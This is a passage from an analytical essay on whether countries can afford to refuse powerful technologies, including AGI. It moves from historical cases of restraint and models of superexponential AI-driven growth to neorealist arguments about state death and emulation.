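I find this reply convincing about the first thirty years, but it leaves the long-run claim untested. If cloning did bring an advantage after a century, and the argument that restraint loses is right, the bans should then start to fail. If they were still in force two centuries later, and some country had grown visibly stronger by cloning, that would be evidence against the argument. Nobody has such evidence yet for any technology whose benefits take so long to appear.

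The countries that built supersonic airliners fared worse than the United States, which did not. Congress stopped funding Boeing's design in 1971 over its cost, its noise and fears for the atmosphere. Britain and France went ahead with Concorde, which flew passengers from 1976 to 2003. Only fourteen entered airline service, and the two governments never recovered what they had spent on development. The Soviet Tu-144 carried passengers for less than a year. Boeing sold hundreds of 747s, which were slower but burned far less fuel per passenger. The American decision therefore hardly counts as restraint, since the technology brought no advantage to forgo. The United States also banned civil supersonic flight over land in 1973, and in June 2025 President Trump ordered the aviation regulator to repeal the ban. By then companies were promising quieter aircraft, so the expected advantage had changed.

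The American renunciation of biological weapons comes closest to restraint under rivalry. President Nixon ended the offensive programme in November 1969, and the military destroyed its stocks over the next few years. A treaty banning such weapons, sponsored by the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union, opened for signature in 1972. The Soviet government signed it but secretly expanded its programme, which came to employ tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. President Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme had continued.

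The United States gave up biological weapons and suffered no visible harm, even though its main rival, the Soviet Union, cheated on a very large scale for two decades. The best explanation is that the United States lost little by abstaining, because it could already deter an attack with nuclear weapons, which are quicker and more predictable than disease. Its officials also reasoned that cheap biological weapons would mostly help poorer states. A state without nuclear weapons might have judged differently. The American example did not persuade Soviet officials, some of whom later said they had assumed the Americans were cheating too.

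None of the four technologies both offered a large, quick advantage and lacked substitutes, so these cases are not evidence for or against the claim that nobody can resist such a technology.

### What the longer lists can show

Four cases cannot settle the question, but larger collections might. The survey behind Maas's Verfassungsblog essay had grown to about 160 candidate cases when he described it elsewhere, though he warned that many needed much more investigation. The *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* at AI Impacts, a research group that studies the long-term effects of AI, has a shorter list and a narrower definition. It covers actors that could have expected substantial value from a technology but passed it up because of harms that would not fall directly on them. This definition excludes most cases of prudent self-interest and probably Nixon's decision.

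AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* estimates that geoengineering, the deliberate cooling of the planet, would be worth between one and ten trillion dollars a year by the middle of the century, yet countries have resisted it. A country that cools the planet also cools it for its rivals, so it gains no advantage over them by going first. Human challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine sooner, are similar because countries that refuse them can still buy the vaccine. Korzekwa (2023), in *What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project*, draws lessons from case studies of these trials, geoengineering and nuclear power. Geoengineering and challenge trials show that people will forgo great benefits for ethical reasons or out of caution, but they are much weaker evidence about whether people will accept a loss relative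 to a rival.

A list of resisted technologies also can't show how common restraint is, because it leaves out how many tempting technologies people faced. If people resisted 160 technologies out of 200, restraint is normal, but if they resisted 160 out of 20,000, they resisted fewer than one in a hundred. Lists of famous bans that failed, which Barnett and colleagues draw on freely, have the same defect.

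Most modern bans are also too young to show whether bans last. If every ban had a 2 percent chance of repeal each year, about 55 percent would survive their first thirty years, and a survey at that point would make bans look durable. Fewer than one in 20,000 would last 500 years. A better study would start from technologies that informed people at some past date considered valuable and feasible, score each on the four features, and follow all of them to the present. Until somebody does this, the lists support only the conclusion that restraint is common where the relative advantage is small or a substitute is available, and there is little evidence for restraint in other cases.

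### Inventing a technology and using it widely

How much an actor loses by holding back also depends on the stage of the technology's life. In *The Rise and Fall of Great Technologies and Powers*, Ding (2021) argues that a country rises among the great powers during an industrial revolution by spreading general-purpose technologies, which keep improving, have uses across the whole economy and make other inventions more valuable. The standard account is that it rises by dominating innovation in a few new industries and collecting monopoly profits from them. Spreading a general-purpose technology takes a long time and depends on how many people have the skills to use it.

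Ding tests the two accounts on Britain's rise in the first industrial revolution, its loss of the lead to the United States and Germany in the second, and Japan's challenge to the United States in computing. The Japanese case separates the accounts most clearly. Japanese firms came to dominate the production of key information technologies, so under the standard account Japan should have overtaken the United States. But American businesses used computers more widely, and in the 1990s Japan stopped catching up. Japan also had other troubles then, including a collapse in property and share prices, and three revolutions are a small sample. Still, Ding finds that diffusion explains all three better than leadership in new industries does.

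The same may hold for military power. Ding and Dafoe (2023) write in *Engines of power* that theories of military innovation concentrate on narrow inventions such as aircraft carriers and nuclear weapons, although steam engines, electricity and computers have arguably changed war more profoundly. A country that refuses a particular weapon may find another, but if it keeps electricity out of its factories, it weakens the industry that supplies its army.

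A restrainer may therefore lose little by declining to invent something first, provided that it keeps the skills to adopt the technology later. Upland could let Lowland build the first engines, watch for accidents, and train mechanics in the meantime. A country loses more by refusing to let a general-purpose technology spread, even if it invented the technology. A country that never trains mechanics may fall just as far behind as one that bans the engine, without having decided to give anything up. Upland's plan also assumes that the new technology will spread as slowly as past ones, which gave latecomers decades to change their minds.

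## How explosive growth raises the cost of waiting

Upland can let its neighbour go first and catch up later only if growth is slow. Some economists and AI researchers think AGI would make growth superexponential, meaning that the percentage growth rate itself keeps rising. A country that loses two years stays behind by the same percentage for ever under ordinary exponential growth, but under superexponential growth the percentage gap widens each year, even after the country adopts the technology and follows the same path as its rivals.

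### How machines that replace workers could speed up growth

A country can invest its output in machines and buildings, but it can't manufacture workers. Extra machines add less and less to output because there are too few people to run them. If machines could do every job, the country could invest its output in labour too. Twice the output would pay for twice as many machine workers, which would double output again.

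On its own, this loop produces fast exponential growth, since output and investment double together and the percentage rate stays constant. Adding research to the loop makes the rate rise. A larger economy pays for more research, which makes the machines better or cheaper and shortens the time to the next doubling. Tom Davidson relies on both loops in *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), an essay from Forethought, a group that studies the transition to advanced AI.

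Growth may have worked this way before. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) recounts the economist Michael Kremer's finding that over the last million years, the larger the human population was, the faster it grew. More people came up with more ideas, which made it possible to feed a larger population. This feedback loop ended when people in rich countries stopped having more children as their incomes rose. AGI would restore it, with additional machines taking the role that additional people once played.

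Research can do its part only if ideas don't become hard to find too quickly. Ord starts from a standard model that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. Let A be the efficiency of AI software and L the amount of research labour. Then

yearly improvement in A ∝ L^λ × A^(1 − β)

where λ is below 1 if researchers duplicate one another's work, and β is larger the faster good ideas run out. When AI does the research, a fixed stock of computers supplies labour in proportion to A, and the right-hand side becomes A^(1 + λ − β). Progress accelerates if λ is larger than β, and slows if it is smaller.

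The balance can also be expressed as the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles, which must be above 1 for progress to accelerate. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 for three subfields of AI. If those values held after full automation and nothing else got in the way, AI research would go ten times faster within about a year and a half. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) argues that cleverer AI would not be enough to sustain this acceleration. Efficiency gains take the place of population growth, because they let the same computers run more automated researchers.

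AI research is a small part of the economy. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) links it to the rest through a second loop, in which higher output funds further research. In the paper's simulation, full automation of software research and 5 percent automation elsewhere lead within six years to a singularity, the point at which output in the model becomes infinite.

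### Bottlenecks, scarce inputs and slow adoption

Davidson acknowledges that most economists don't expect AGI to speed up growth much, often because they think some tasks will be hard to automate. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) models production as a set of tasks that are all essential and substitute poorly for one another. In this model, total output stays finite even if the output of most tasks is infinite, because the scarcest tasks limit it. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) gives the example of computers that invert matrices very quickly while people still have to decide which matrix to invert.

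Jones and Tonetti fit their model to American data and project it forward. If AI continues the past pace of automation, growth reaches only 2.5 percent a year by 2075. If the whole economy automates as fast as the computer industry has, incomes in the model become infinite around 2060. They warn that their numbers may change, and they relied on ChatGPT to identify which tasks firms had automated each year, a step they call heroic. Even in the extreme case, growth explodes only when machines take over the last weak links, the tasks that hold back total output. An actor that exercises restraint could therefore trail its rivals by a little for decades and then by a great deal.

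Davidson and colleagues reply that bottlenecks don't prevent an explosion if automation advances fast enough. So the disagreement is largely about how quickly machines will take over the last tasks, and as Chan and colleagues admit, nobody has good data on which tasks those will be.

Scarce inputs could also slow growth. AI researchers need computers for experiments. If those experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs, the limited data suggest that software advances alone could not cause an explosion, but nobody knows whether they must. Training a leading model can take three months or more. The supply of internet text is growing too slowly to support even today's pace of progress after 2028, although AI systems can learn mathematics and programming by checking their own attempts. Outside computing, new factories and power lines take years to build, however good their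 designers are.

Businesses have been slow to benefit from the AI they already have. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey of more than 5,000 executives, nine in ten of whom reported that AI had no effect on their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise output by only 0.8 percent over the next three years. Local political opposition has also been an obstacle, leading to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

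Forecasts of growth from AI vary widely. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) compares published scenarios that range from an extra 0.12 percent a year, based on work by the economist Daron Acemoglu, to total growth of 30 percent a year, which the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner thought possible by the end of the decade. At the low rate, a country that adopts AI two years late loses about a quarter of one percent of its output. At the high rate, if the country grows at the usual 2 percent while it waits, the adopters end up about 60 percent ahead.

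### Where the evidence stands in late 2026

The most direct evidence comes from AI research. Cunningham and colleagues ask whether AI progress could keep accelerating if the number of researchers and the supply of computing power stopped growing. Better software makes AI more capable, more capable AI adds to research effort, and research effort improves the software. They measure each link as an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity that follows from a 1 percent change in another, and multiply the three. If the product is above 1, the acceleration sustains itself.

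They estimate the return to research at about 1, because software efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. They estimate the response of capability to software efficiency at about 6.5, on a scale based on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a general score that the research group Epoch AI calculates from many tests. The remaining link then has to be stronger than 1 divided by 6.5, or about 0.15, which means that a model scoring one point higher on the index would have to make AI research about 15 percent more productive.

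The actual gain seems to have been smaller. Anthropic's models improved by 16 points between February 2025 and the release of Claude Opus 4.8, and the company's engineers reported that AI had made them four times as productive. That works out to a gain of about 9 percent per point, compounded. The authors suspect that the engineers overestimated the benefit, which would make the true figure lower still.

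This calculation is rough. Nine percent is an average over more than a year, and the return appears to be rising, so the newest models could be closer to the threshold. The calculation also relies on a guess about recent research effort, because AI companies don't publish how they divide their spending between staff, experiments and running AI researchers. Two of the researchers who made it wrote in a note for METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, that they could not rule out an extended and rapid acceleration. Chan and colleagues, who include employees of OpenAI and Anthropic, think newer systems are probably approaching the threshold.

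Even if AI research crossed that threshold, the wider economy might not follow. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow abilities, such as making code run faster, from the broad abilities that businesses pay for. Narrow abilities could improve very quickly while broad ones stalled for lack of data. AI's measured contribution to national output is still small. Explosive economic growth is a serious possibility, but the case for it rests on models and on trends in one industry.

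### The price of a delay

If growth does become superexponential, delay costs more than it does today. Suppose Upland and Lowland are equally large and would both grow at the steady rate g, but Upland stands still for d years before it starts. From then on,

Lowland's lead = exp(g × d)

At 3 percent growth, a two-year delay puts Lowland 6 percent ahead. The lead stays at 6 percent as long as both countries keep growing at that rate.

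Davidson illustrates superexponential growth with a hyperbolic equation:

Y(t) = Y0 / (1 − k × Y0 × t)

Here Y0 is output at the start and k is a constant. The growth rate is k times current output, so when a country's output doubles, its growth rate doubles too. Output becomes infinite at time T = 1/(k × Y0). A country that starts at 3 percent annual growth would reach that point in about 33 years.

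At time t, Lowland's output is Y0 × T/(T − t). Upland is where Lowland was d years earlier, at Y0 × T/(T − t + d). Dividing one by the other gives

Lowland's lead = 1 + d / (T − t)

For a delay of two years, the lead grows as follows:

| Years left before T | Lowland's growth rate at that moment | Lowland's output as a multiple of Upland's |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 3.3 percent a year | 1.07 |
| 10 | 10 percent a year | 1.2 |
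| 5 | 20 percent a year | 1.4 |
| 1 | 100 percent a year | 3 |

Upland is two years behind in every row, but Lowland grows more in each two-year period as T approaches. The formula doesn't depend on when the delay happened. If Upland paused thirty years before T and then grew along the same path, it would still have only a third of Lowland's output one year before T. A government that judged the delay by its immediate effect would think it had lost almost nothing.

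A country that refuses permanently falls even further behind. If both countries began at 3 percent growth and only Upland stayed there, its share of their combined output would fall from 50 to 42 percent in the first twenty years. It would reach 10 percent after about 32 years and 1 percent about sixteen months later. If their growth rates instead differed by a constant one percentage point, the fall to 1 percent would take 460 years.

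### What happens when growth levels off

No real economy becomes infinite, and Ord shows that even approaching infinity requires more than a rising growth rate. AI improves in rounds, as one system helps to build the next, and Ord calls the length of each round the generation time. A finite number of finite improvements can't add up to infinity, so a singularity needs infinitely many rounds before T. That can happen only if the generation time shrinks towards zero fast enough for all the rounds to fit before T.

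Ord thinks the doubling time is more likely to reach a minimum, since developers need some time to train a model or build a better chip. Growth would then speed up to a much faster, steady rate and eventually slow as output approached a ceiling. During the steady period, the exponential formula applies again. Davidson estimates that after AGI the stock of machines, factories and other physical capital would double in about a year. If total output grew at the same pace, a country that was two years late would have a quarter of the leader's output, and the ratio would get no worse.

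The ceiling helps latecomers more than any other factor does. Suppose Lowland starts at 3 percent growth and follows Davidson's equation until its economy is a thousand times its original size, then stops growing. At that point, its economy is about sixty times as large as that of Upland, which started two years later. But Upland is also growing explosively, and it reaches the same size two years after Lowland does.

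Upland catches up only if Lowland leaves it alone in the meantime. A sixtyfold advantage would be enough for conquest under almost any conditions, and Chan and colleagues warn that a state could turn even a modest lead in military research into a decisive one. Lowland might also use those two years to claim resources that Upland would need later, including, as Davidson suggests, resources in space. The two countries also might not reach the same ceiling. Ord points out that flaws in the AI that starts the process could halt it early, so a country that started later with a better system might end up ahead.

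An actor that restrains itself permanently can't expect to catch up this way. At 3 percent a year, Upland would take about 230 years to grow a thousandfold, and it might never reach that size, because the limits on an economy without AGI are probably much lower.

### Whether one country could outgrow the world

Davidson uses the hyperbolic equation to ask whether the leader in AI could come to dominate the world economy without attacking anyone. Larger economies grow faster under the equation, so a small lead becomes a large one. A bloc that starts with 55 percent of world output, against a rival with 45 percent, has 76 percent by the time it has grown tenfold and 96 percent when it has grown a hundredfold. The leader's eventual share therefore depends on how much it can grow before it reaches a ceiling.

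Davidson then considers four objections. The first is that countries that trade freely grow together, so the United States, with about a quarter of world output, could not outgrow the others if they traded among themselves. A country or bloc would have to start with more than half of world output to outgrow the rest. Davidson thinks the United States could reach that point through its lead in AI. He estimates that a rise like Britain's in the industrial revolution, which he puts at eightfold, would take the American share to about 70 percent. (The multiplication has to apply to the ratio of American output to everyone else's, because eight times a quarter would exceed total world output.) The United States and its allies together already produce more than half.

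No country makes everything it needs. The supply chain for advanced chips runs through many countries, and a country that cut itself off would have to rebuild essential steps. Davidson accepts that this would be expensive but doubts that it would stop a determined leading country. If a sudden break cut every country's output by two-thirds, a country with more than half of the total would still have more than half. It could also separate gradually, or threaten to separate in order to get favourable terms. When output doubles every year or faster, a country can quickly recover from a temporary loss.

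He takes the spread of technology more seriously. A leader has to discover things that followers can copy, which is partly how Japan and China grew much faster than the United States for decades. The Chinese company DeepSeek built its R1 model partly by copying and improving on American training methods. Robots and chips are hard to keep secret because a buyer can take them apart. AI companies would also have strong commercial reasons to sell abroad, since most of the world's factories, workers and raw materials are outside any one country. American AI might direct workers in German factories to build robots, which would then build more robots in Germany.

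A government that wanted to prevent diffusion would have to block profitable sales, which would make its own citizens poorer. Davidson thinks a country could do this only with great effort and tight internal coordination. He thinks the most likely case is an American-led bloc extending today's export controls on chips to outgrow authoritarian countries. He can also imagine a small group seizing power and using obedient AI to run the government. He is unsure whether diffusion would defeat such attempts, and this is the weakest point in his argument.

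Davidson's last objection is that outgrowing others sets a dangerous precedent. If 51 of 100 equal partners can leave the other 49 behind, then 26 of those 51 can do the same to the other 25, and anyone who foresees this has a reason not to start. He doubts that this risk would deter a bloc. A shared ideology could keep the members together, and a single country's government could stop part of its own economy from breaking away.

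Davidson also thinks it unlikely but possible that a company could outgrow the rest of the world. The company might acquire $1 trillion of physical capital while it had a monopoly on the best AI. It would then have to double that capital every month to overtake the $400 trillion held elsewhere within nine months.

### What helps a country that never adopts

All four objections are about countries that want AGI but are behind. They help much less if a country refuses it.

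Diffusion helps a country catch up only if it is willing to copy. Upland cannot use a leaked design unless it repeals its ban. Diffusion may even leave Upland worse off, since every other laggard that copies Lowland becomes another fast-growing rival. But if copying is easy, Upland can repeal a mistaken ban later and catch up more easily, provided that it is still independent.

Trade offers more to a permanent restrainer. If Upland bans the use of AGI but not the purchase of AGI-made products, it could sell its land, minerals or handmade goods to faster-growing neighbours and buy what their machines produce. Its income would then rise with theirs, although it would come to depend on them. Upland would have some bargaining power for as long as adopters need something that only Uplanders can make. But adopters can replace a supplier gradually, and AGI would make that easier.

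Bloc members' fear of setting a precedent gives Upland hardly any protection. They might refuse to exclude a willing partner because they could be excluded next, but leaving out a country that stays out by choice doesn't threaten any member's place.

Producing half of world output doesn't protect restrainers either, because that threshold assumes that everyone has the same constant k in the growth equation. If AGI made the adopters' k ten times larger, a bloc of restrainers would need ten times the adopters' output, or 91 percent of the world's, to match their growth rate. Even then, the bloc would have to stop the adopters from catching up by copying its other technologies.

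A country might instead accept AGI for most work and reserve a few tasks, such as judging and teaching, for people. The weak-link model of Jones and Tonetti gives a rough idea of how this would limit output. Suppose all tasks are equally important, workers are evenly spread among them, and the elasticity of substitution (how easily more of one task makes up for less of another) is 0.5. If people keep 5 percent of the tasks and machines do the rest in unlimited quantities, output can rise to 20 times its original level, or 400 times if all the displaced workers move into the reserved tasks. Upland would then be far richer than any country today, but its share of the valley's output would keep falling as long as Lowland, which reserved no tasks, kept growing.

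## States that fail to copy their rivals

A shrinking share of the valley's output would not by itself end Upland's independence or make its assembly repeal the ban. In *Theory of International Politics* (1979), the founding book of neorealism, Kenneth Waltz explained how rivalry between states might do both.

Waltz used "anarchy" to mean the lack of any authority above states. Under anarchy, each state must look after itself, and one that does this badly will suffer. He thought two mechanisms then make states alike: selection, which he called competition, and emulation, which he attributed to "socialization". His main example of emulation was the Prussian general staff, a permanent body of officers who planned wars in advance. After Prussia beat Austria in 1866 and France in 1870, the major continental powers and Japan copied it. Britain and the United States did not, which Waltz explained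 by saying they were outside the immediate arena of competition. His theory therefore allowed from the start that a sheltered state can ignore its rivals' methods.

Rendall (2022), in *Realism, reckless states, and natural selection*, traces Waltz's reasoning to the economists Armen Alchian and Stephen Enke, who around 1950 wanted to explain why firms seem to maximise profits even though managers can't do the necessary calculations. Enke compared successful firms to houseflies that survive a cold night because they happen to be indoors, not because they are cleverer than the flies that die outside. Similarly, states can end up with effective armies even if no government was wise.

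This limits what anyone can predict. Mearsheimer (2009), in *Reckless States and Realism*, notes that Waltz expected states to act foolishly quite often and claimed only that they would usually suffer for it. He thinks the theory therefore can't explain what states do, and is unreliable about outcomes too, because those depend largely on how the great powers behave. Waltz's theory doesn't predict whether Upland will repeal its ban, only that Upland will tend to be worse off if it doesn't.

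States often copy their rivals because they fear being destroyed if they don't. In 1931 Stalin told Soviet managers that their country was fifty or a hundred years behind the advanced countries and had to close the gap in ten years or be destroyed. Germany invaded ten years later. But if states that fall behind are rarely destroyed, that fear is exaggerated, and governments have more freedom not to copy their rivals than they think.

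### How often states die

Waltz himself noted that few states die. He offered to bet that the United States, the Soviet Union, France, Egypt, Thailand and Uganda would outlast Ford, IBM, Shell, Unilever and Massey-Ferguson. (The Soviet Union was gone within thirteen years, and most of the companies are still trading.)

The political scientist Tanisha Fazal made the first systematic study of state death. She counted 207 states between 1816 and 2000, of which 66 died, 50 of them violently. Nearly half of the states that existed in 1816 are gone, according to her book *State Death*. Between 1816 and 1945, a state disappeared about every three years. After that, violent state death virtually ceased, according to Fazal's *State Death in the International System* (2004). The clearest later cases are South Vietnam, which the North conquered in 1975, and Kuwait, which Iraq annexed in 1990 and lost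 seven months later. Tibet, which China took over in 1950 and 1951, is a third if one counts it as a state. Voluntary unions and break-ups, such as those of Germany and Czechoslovakia, have far outpaced violent deaths, according to a passage from Fazal's book quoted in *what's the difference?* (2022).

These counts imply that selection was much faster before 1945 than after. If there were about 50 states at a time before 1945, one death every three years means each state had a 0.67 percent risk of dying each year, close to the median rate at which New Guinea's clans went extinct. Three deaths in eighty years among some 150 states means an annual risk of 0.025 percent. By the same calculation as for the clans, a practice that protected a state completely would take about 660 years to spread from 10 to 90 percent of states at the earlier rate, and more than 17,000 years at the later one.

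Selection also has to eliminate the states that fail to copy their rivals. Fazal finds only a tenuous link between a state's power and its survival. Buffer states, which lie between two rivals, were especially likely to die, because each rival feared that the other would take the territory first. Poland kept a small army while its neighbours built large ones, but in 1788 its parliament voted to enlarge the army to 100,000 men, and in 1791 it adopted a stronger constitution. These attempts to copy its rivals came too late and gave them a reason to hurry. Russia invaded in 1792, and by 1795 Russia, Prussia and Austria had divided up the whole country.

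The low death rate of states since 1945 has several possible causes. Fazal credits a norm against conquest that the United States backed. If she is right, American enforcement of borders has protected states that exercise restraint, without banning any technology. That protection could lapse if American power or interest declined. A newer book by the political scientist Douglas Lemke casts some doubt on this explanation. He also counts groups that hold territory without foreign recognition, such as Somaliland. PRIO, the peace research institute in Oslo, reports his finding that the post-1945 norm seems to have lowered the death rate of these groups more than that of sovereign states, the opposite of what one would expect from a rule that protects sovereignty. Nuclear weapons and alliances may explain part of the decline.

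*The Evolution of Territorial Conquest After 1945* (2020) finds that attempts to conquer parts of states remained far more common than earlier researchers thought, and that challengers now more often seize small regions. A weak state today is therefore more likely to lose part of its territory than to cease to exist.

### Losing rank

Waltz answered the point about the low death rate of states by comparing great powers to firms in a market with a few giants, where bankruptcies are rare but fortunes rise and fall. On this view, losing great-power rank is the relevant kind of death.

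Rendall thinks this reply is good but changes the theory. If states compete for rank, selection favours those that behave as though they wanted influence, and these need not be the safest. Sweden left great-power politics in the eighteenth century and had three centuries of relative tranquillity. Prussia stayed in and rose to lead a united Germany, which twice tried to dominate Europe and ended up partitioned. Spain, Portugal and the Netherlands also left great-power politics and survived, while stronger states collapsed.

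Loss of rank is rare too. The political scientist Jack Levy dated each state's time as a great power between 1495 and 1975. By his dates, the Ottoman Empire lost that rank in 1699, the Netherlands in 1713, Sweden in 1721, Spain in 1808, Austria-Hungary in 1918, Italy in 1943 and Japan in 1945. That is about one loss every seventy years, too few to say much about causes. In the clearest cases, the Dutch and the Swedes fell behind because they had few people and their larger rivals caught up. Both had been leading military innovators whom other armies copied, so a failure to copy does not explain why they lost rank.

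A state can make up for one handicap with an advantage elsewhere. Rendall argues that democracies pursue influence less aggressively than authoritarian great powers because their voters put security first. By Waltz's logic, the democracies should have lost ground in the Cold War. The Soviet Union did compete harder, but its economy was smaller and less productive, and the democracies' wealth made up for their weaker effort. A state that bans one technology could likewise compensate by being unusually good at using others.

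### The armies that copied Prussia

If selection by death is slow, Waltz's theory has to rely mostly on emulation. João Resende-Santos tested this mechanism in *Neorealism, States, and the Modern Mass Army* (2007), which follows Argentina, Brazil and Chile from the 1870s to the 1930s. He argues that states copy faster and more thoroughly the more threatened they are, and that they choose the model that has succeeded in war.

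South American armies followed the French model before 1870 but turned to Germany after Prussia defeated France. Chile did so before Argentina and Brazil. It had beaten Peru and Bolivia in a war that ended in 1883, but it feared that they would seek revenge and that it would also have to fight Argentina. In 1885 it hired a Prussian captain, Emil Körner, to train its officers, and in 1900 it introduced conscription. Argentina, which came close to war with Chile over their Andean border, opened a war academy with German instructors in 1900 and introduced conscription a year later. Brazil faced less danger and moved more slowly. It sent a few groups of officers to Germany from 1906 and passed a conscription law in 1908, but did not apply the law until 1916. After the First World War, it hired a French mission.

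The timing fits the theory well, but the choice of model fits less well. Peru hired French officers in 1896, 25 years after Prussia defeated France, and Chile already had German officers. Prestige and salesmanship may also have mattered, since Körner helped German manufacturers sell arms to Chile.

The larger difficulty is that nobody found out whether copying was necessary, because Argentina and Chile settled their quarrel in 1902 and none of the three countries went to war with another afterwards. The case is evidence that frightened governments copy, but not that a government which refused would have lost its country. Paraguay survived as a state even after losing much of its territory and a large part of its population in its war against Brazil, Argentina and Uruguay from 1864 to 1870.

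States under equal threat don't all copy their rivals to the same extent. Jeffrey Taliaferro's 2006 article "State Building for Future Wars" attributes the difference to governments' unequal power to extract the money, recruits and obedience that reform requires. That power depends on their institutions, on nationalism and on whether the prevailing ideology favours a strong state. A threatened government with much of this power copies its rivals, while one with little tends to keep its old methods, at least for a while, because it can't force reform on those who would lose by it. A secure and capable government can experiment with new methods of its own.

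Japan and China faced the same Western navies but treated railways differently. Japan opened its first railway in 1872. When foreign merchants built a short line near Shanghai in 1876, Chinese officials bought it the following year and tore it up. Japan defeated China in 1895 and took Taiwan, though China survived as a state.

Taliaferro's argument implies that restraint is hard to identify in the historical record, because a government that cannot adopt a technology looks, from outside, much like one that has decided against it. A capable government that exercises restraint can reverse its decision when a threat appears, but an incapable one may still be unable to adopt the technology.

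### Two centuries of adoption

*Technological Change and the International System*, by Helen Milner and Sondre Solstad, offers the broadest evidence on emulation, going beyond South American armies to cover twenty technologies in nearly 160 countries from 1820 to 2008. Foreign inventions account for an estimated 90 percent or more of technology-based productivity growth in most countries, so most governments are in practice deciding whether to let in technology that already exists elsewhere.

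Milner and Solstad begin with a model of a government under pressure from two sides. Established firms want it to block a new technology, and consumers want it to allow one. The government also faces some chance of a dispute with a foreign state, and the technology improves its odds. When the two states are badly matched, the weaker backs down. When they are close in strength, neither does. If power is spread evenly, close matches are more common, so an extra bit of strength is worth more. The government then chooses the level of support for the technology, s, that maximises

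3 × V(s) + firms' gain from s + consumers' gain from s

where V is the expected result of foreign disputes and the firms' gain is negative. V counts three times because the government, the firms and the consumers all suffer if the country loses. In the model, a more competitive world makes V more sensitive to s, so even the firms that dislike the technology fight it less hard.

To test this, Milner and Solstad measure adoption as the yearly percentage growth in the number of units per person, such as kilometres of railway or telephones. They drop each technology once it becomes outdated, so that a decline in telegrams after the telephone arrives doesn't count as a failure to adopt. They measure power by each state's average share of the world's population, urban population, military spending, soldiers, iron and steel, and energy use. If sᵢ is the share of state i, and there are n states,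 the concentration of power is

C = √[(Σ sᵢ² − 1/n) / (1 − 1/n)]

C is 0 if all states have equal shares and 1 if one state has everything. If one of 100 states holds 28 percent and the rest have equal shares, C is about 0.27. The actual figure ranged from 0.22 to 0.42.

When concentration falls by one standard deviation, from 0.28 to 0.24, adoption speeds up from 4.26 to 5.6 percent a year. Over thirty years, a country's units per person would grow about 3.6-fold at the slower rate and 5.4-fold at the faster rate. The estimated effect is larger than that of a comparable change in democracy, civil war or interstate war. Changes in concentration also help to predict later adoption, but adoption does not help to predict later concentration. Excluding televisions and cash machines, which are of little use in a conflict, increases the estimated effect by about 20 percent, as the theory predicts.

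The paper includes a case study of Sweden, whose parliament had debated and rejected state funding for railways for more than a quarter of a century. Landowners feared the political effects of industry, and some opponents warned that trains would spread cholera. The Crimean War broke out in October 1853 and dominated the parliamentary session that began the next month. Parliament soon agreed to pay for the main lines, which supporters compared to fortifications. By the early 1870s, Sweden was spending almost 15 percent of government revenue on building railways. Its politicians had known for years that trains could move troops, so what changed was their fear of war. But the global concentration of power had fallen by only a third of a standard deviation since 1845, which by the paper's estimate would speed up adoption by less than half a percentage point a year. A war between great powers,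 one of them Sweden's neighbour Russia, probably did more to change minds than the global distribution of power.

The statistics also have weaknesses. The main regression has more than 82,000 observations, but every country shares the same concentration figure in a given year, so there are only 188 yearly values of that figure, and those of neighbouring years are similar. Anything else that changed worldwide at the same time could explain part of the estimated effect. Controlling for the spread of democracy in the worldwide test shrinks the effect by about a third. Power and technology are also hard to separate because the measure of power includes steel and energy, although the result holds without them.

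The study is also limited as evidence about restraint. It includes its twenty technologies because many countries came to use them widely, so it would leave out a technology that most states had refused. The data don't distinguish a government that refuses railways on principle from one that can't afford them, and they don't cover what happened to countries that lagged.

If the finding holds, dispersed power makes governments more eager to adopt a technology, and it may also make the technology easier to buy. Milner and Solstad suggest that a few dominant powers can agree to withhold a technology from everyone else, as the United States and the Soviet Union did to some extent with nuclear technology, while many competing powers are tempted to sell. Adoption would continue under more concentrated power, but more slowly. They estimate that a one-standard-deviation rise in concentration would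 reduce it to about 2.9 percent a year.

### How states survive without copying

Historians and political scientists have objected that Waltz left out most of what weak states do. Paul Schroeder, a historian of European diplomacy, argued in 1994 that threatened states often hid by declaring neutrality or keeping quiet until the danger passed. Others specialised by doing something useful enough that the great powers preferred to leave them alone. Switzerland did both. In 1815 the great powers recognised its permanent neutrality, which kept the Alpine passes out of any one rival's hands. Hiding is risky, however. Germany invaded Belgium in 1914 despite a treaty that guaranteed Belgian neutrality.

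In *The Sovereign State and Its Competitors* (1994), Hendrik Spruyt asked why territorial states replaced the other kinds of organisation that flourished in late medieval Europe, such as the Hanseatic League of trading towns. War was part of the reason, but kings also preferred to deal with rulers who had clear borders and could bind their subjects to a treaty, which the League could not do. States therefore recognised other states and excluded the rest. If states survive partly because other states recognise them, a state can refuse a technology and still be recognised, provided it keeps its agreements.

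Tibet had neither international recognition nor a modern army when Chinese troops attacked in 1950. In the 1920s its monasteries had opposed the Thirteenth Dalai Lama's plans for a larger army on the British model, and in 1926 the government closed an English school that had opened three years earlier. Tibet also did little to win recognition abroad. When the attack came, it had a few thousand poorly equipped soldiers and no foreign government willing to fight for it. No other modern case comes closer to the outcome that Waltz's argument predicts. But China had hundreds of times as many people, so a better army might only have delayed defeat, and recognition might have helped more.

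Alexander Wendt made the most fundamental objection in *Social Theory of International Politics* (1999). He argued that anarchy has no fixed consequences, because states may treat one another as enemies, rivals or friends. Enemies deny each other's right to exist, while rivals accept it but still compete and sometimes fight. Wendt thought that most states had been rivals since the seventeenth century. He cited the low death rate of states as evidence, since many tiny states survive even though they could never defend themselves. On his view, the penalty for falling behind depends on which of these relationships prevails.

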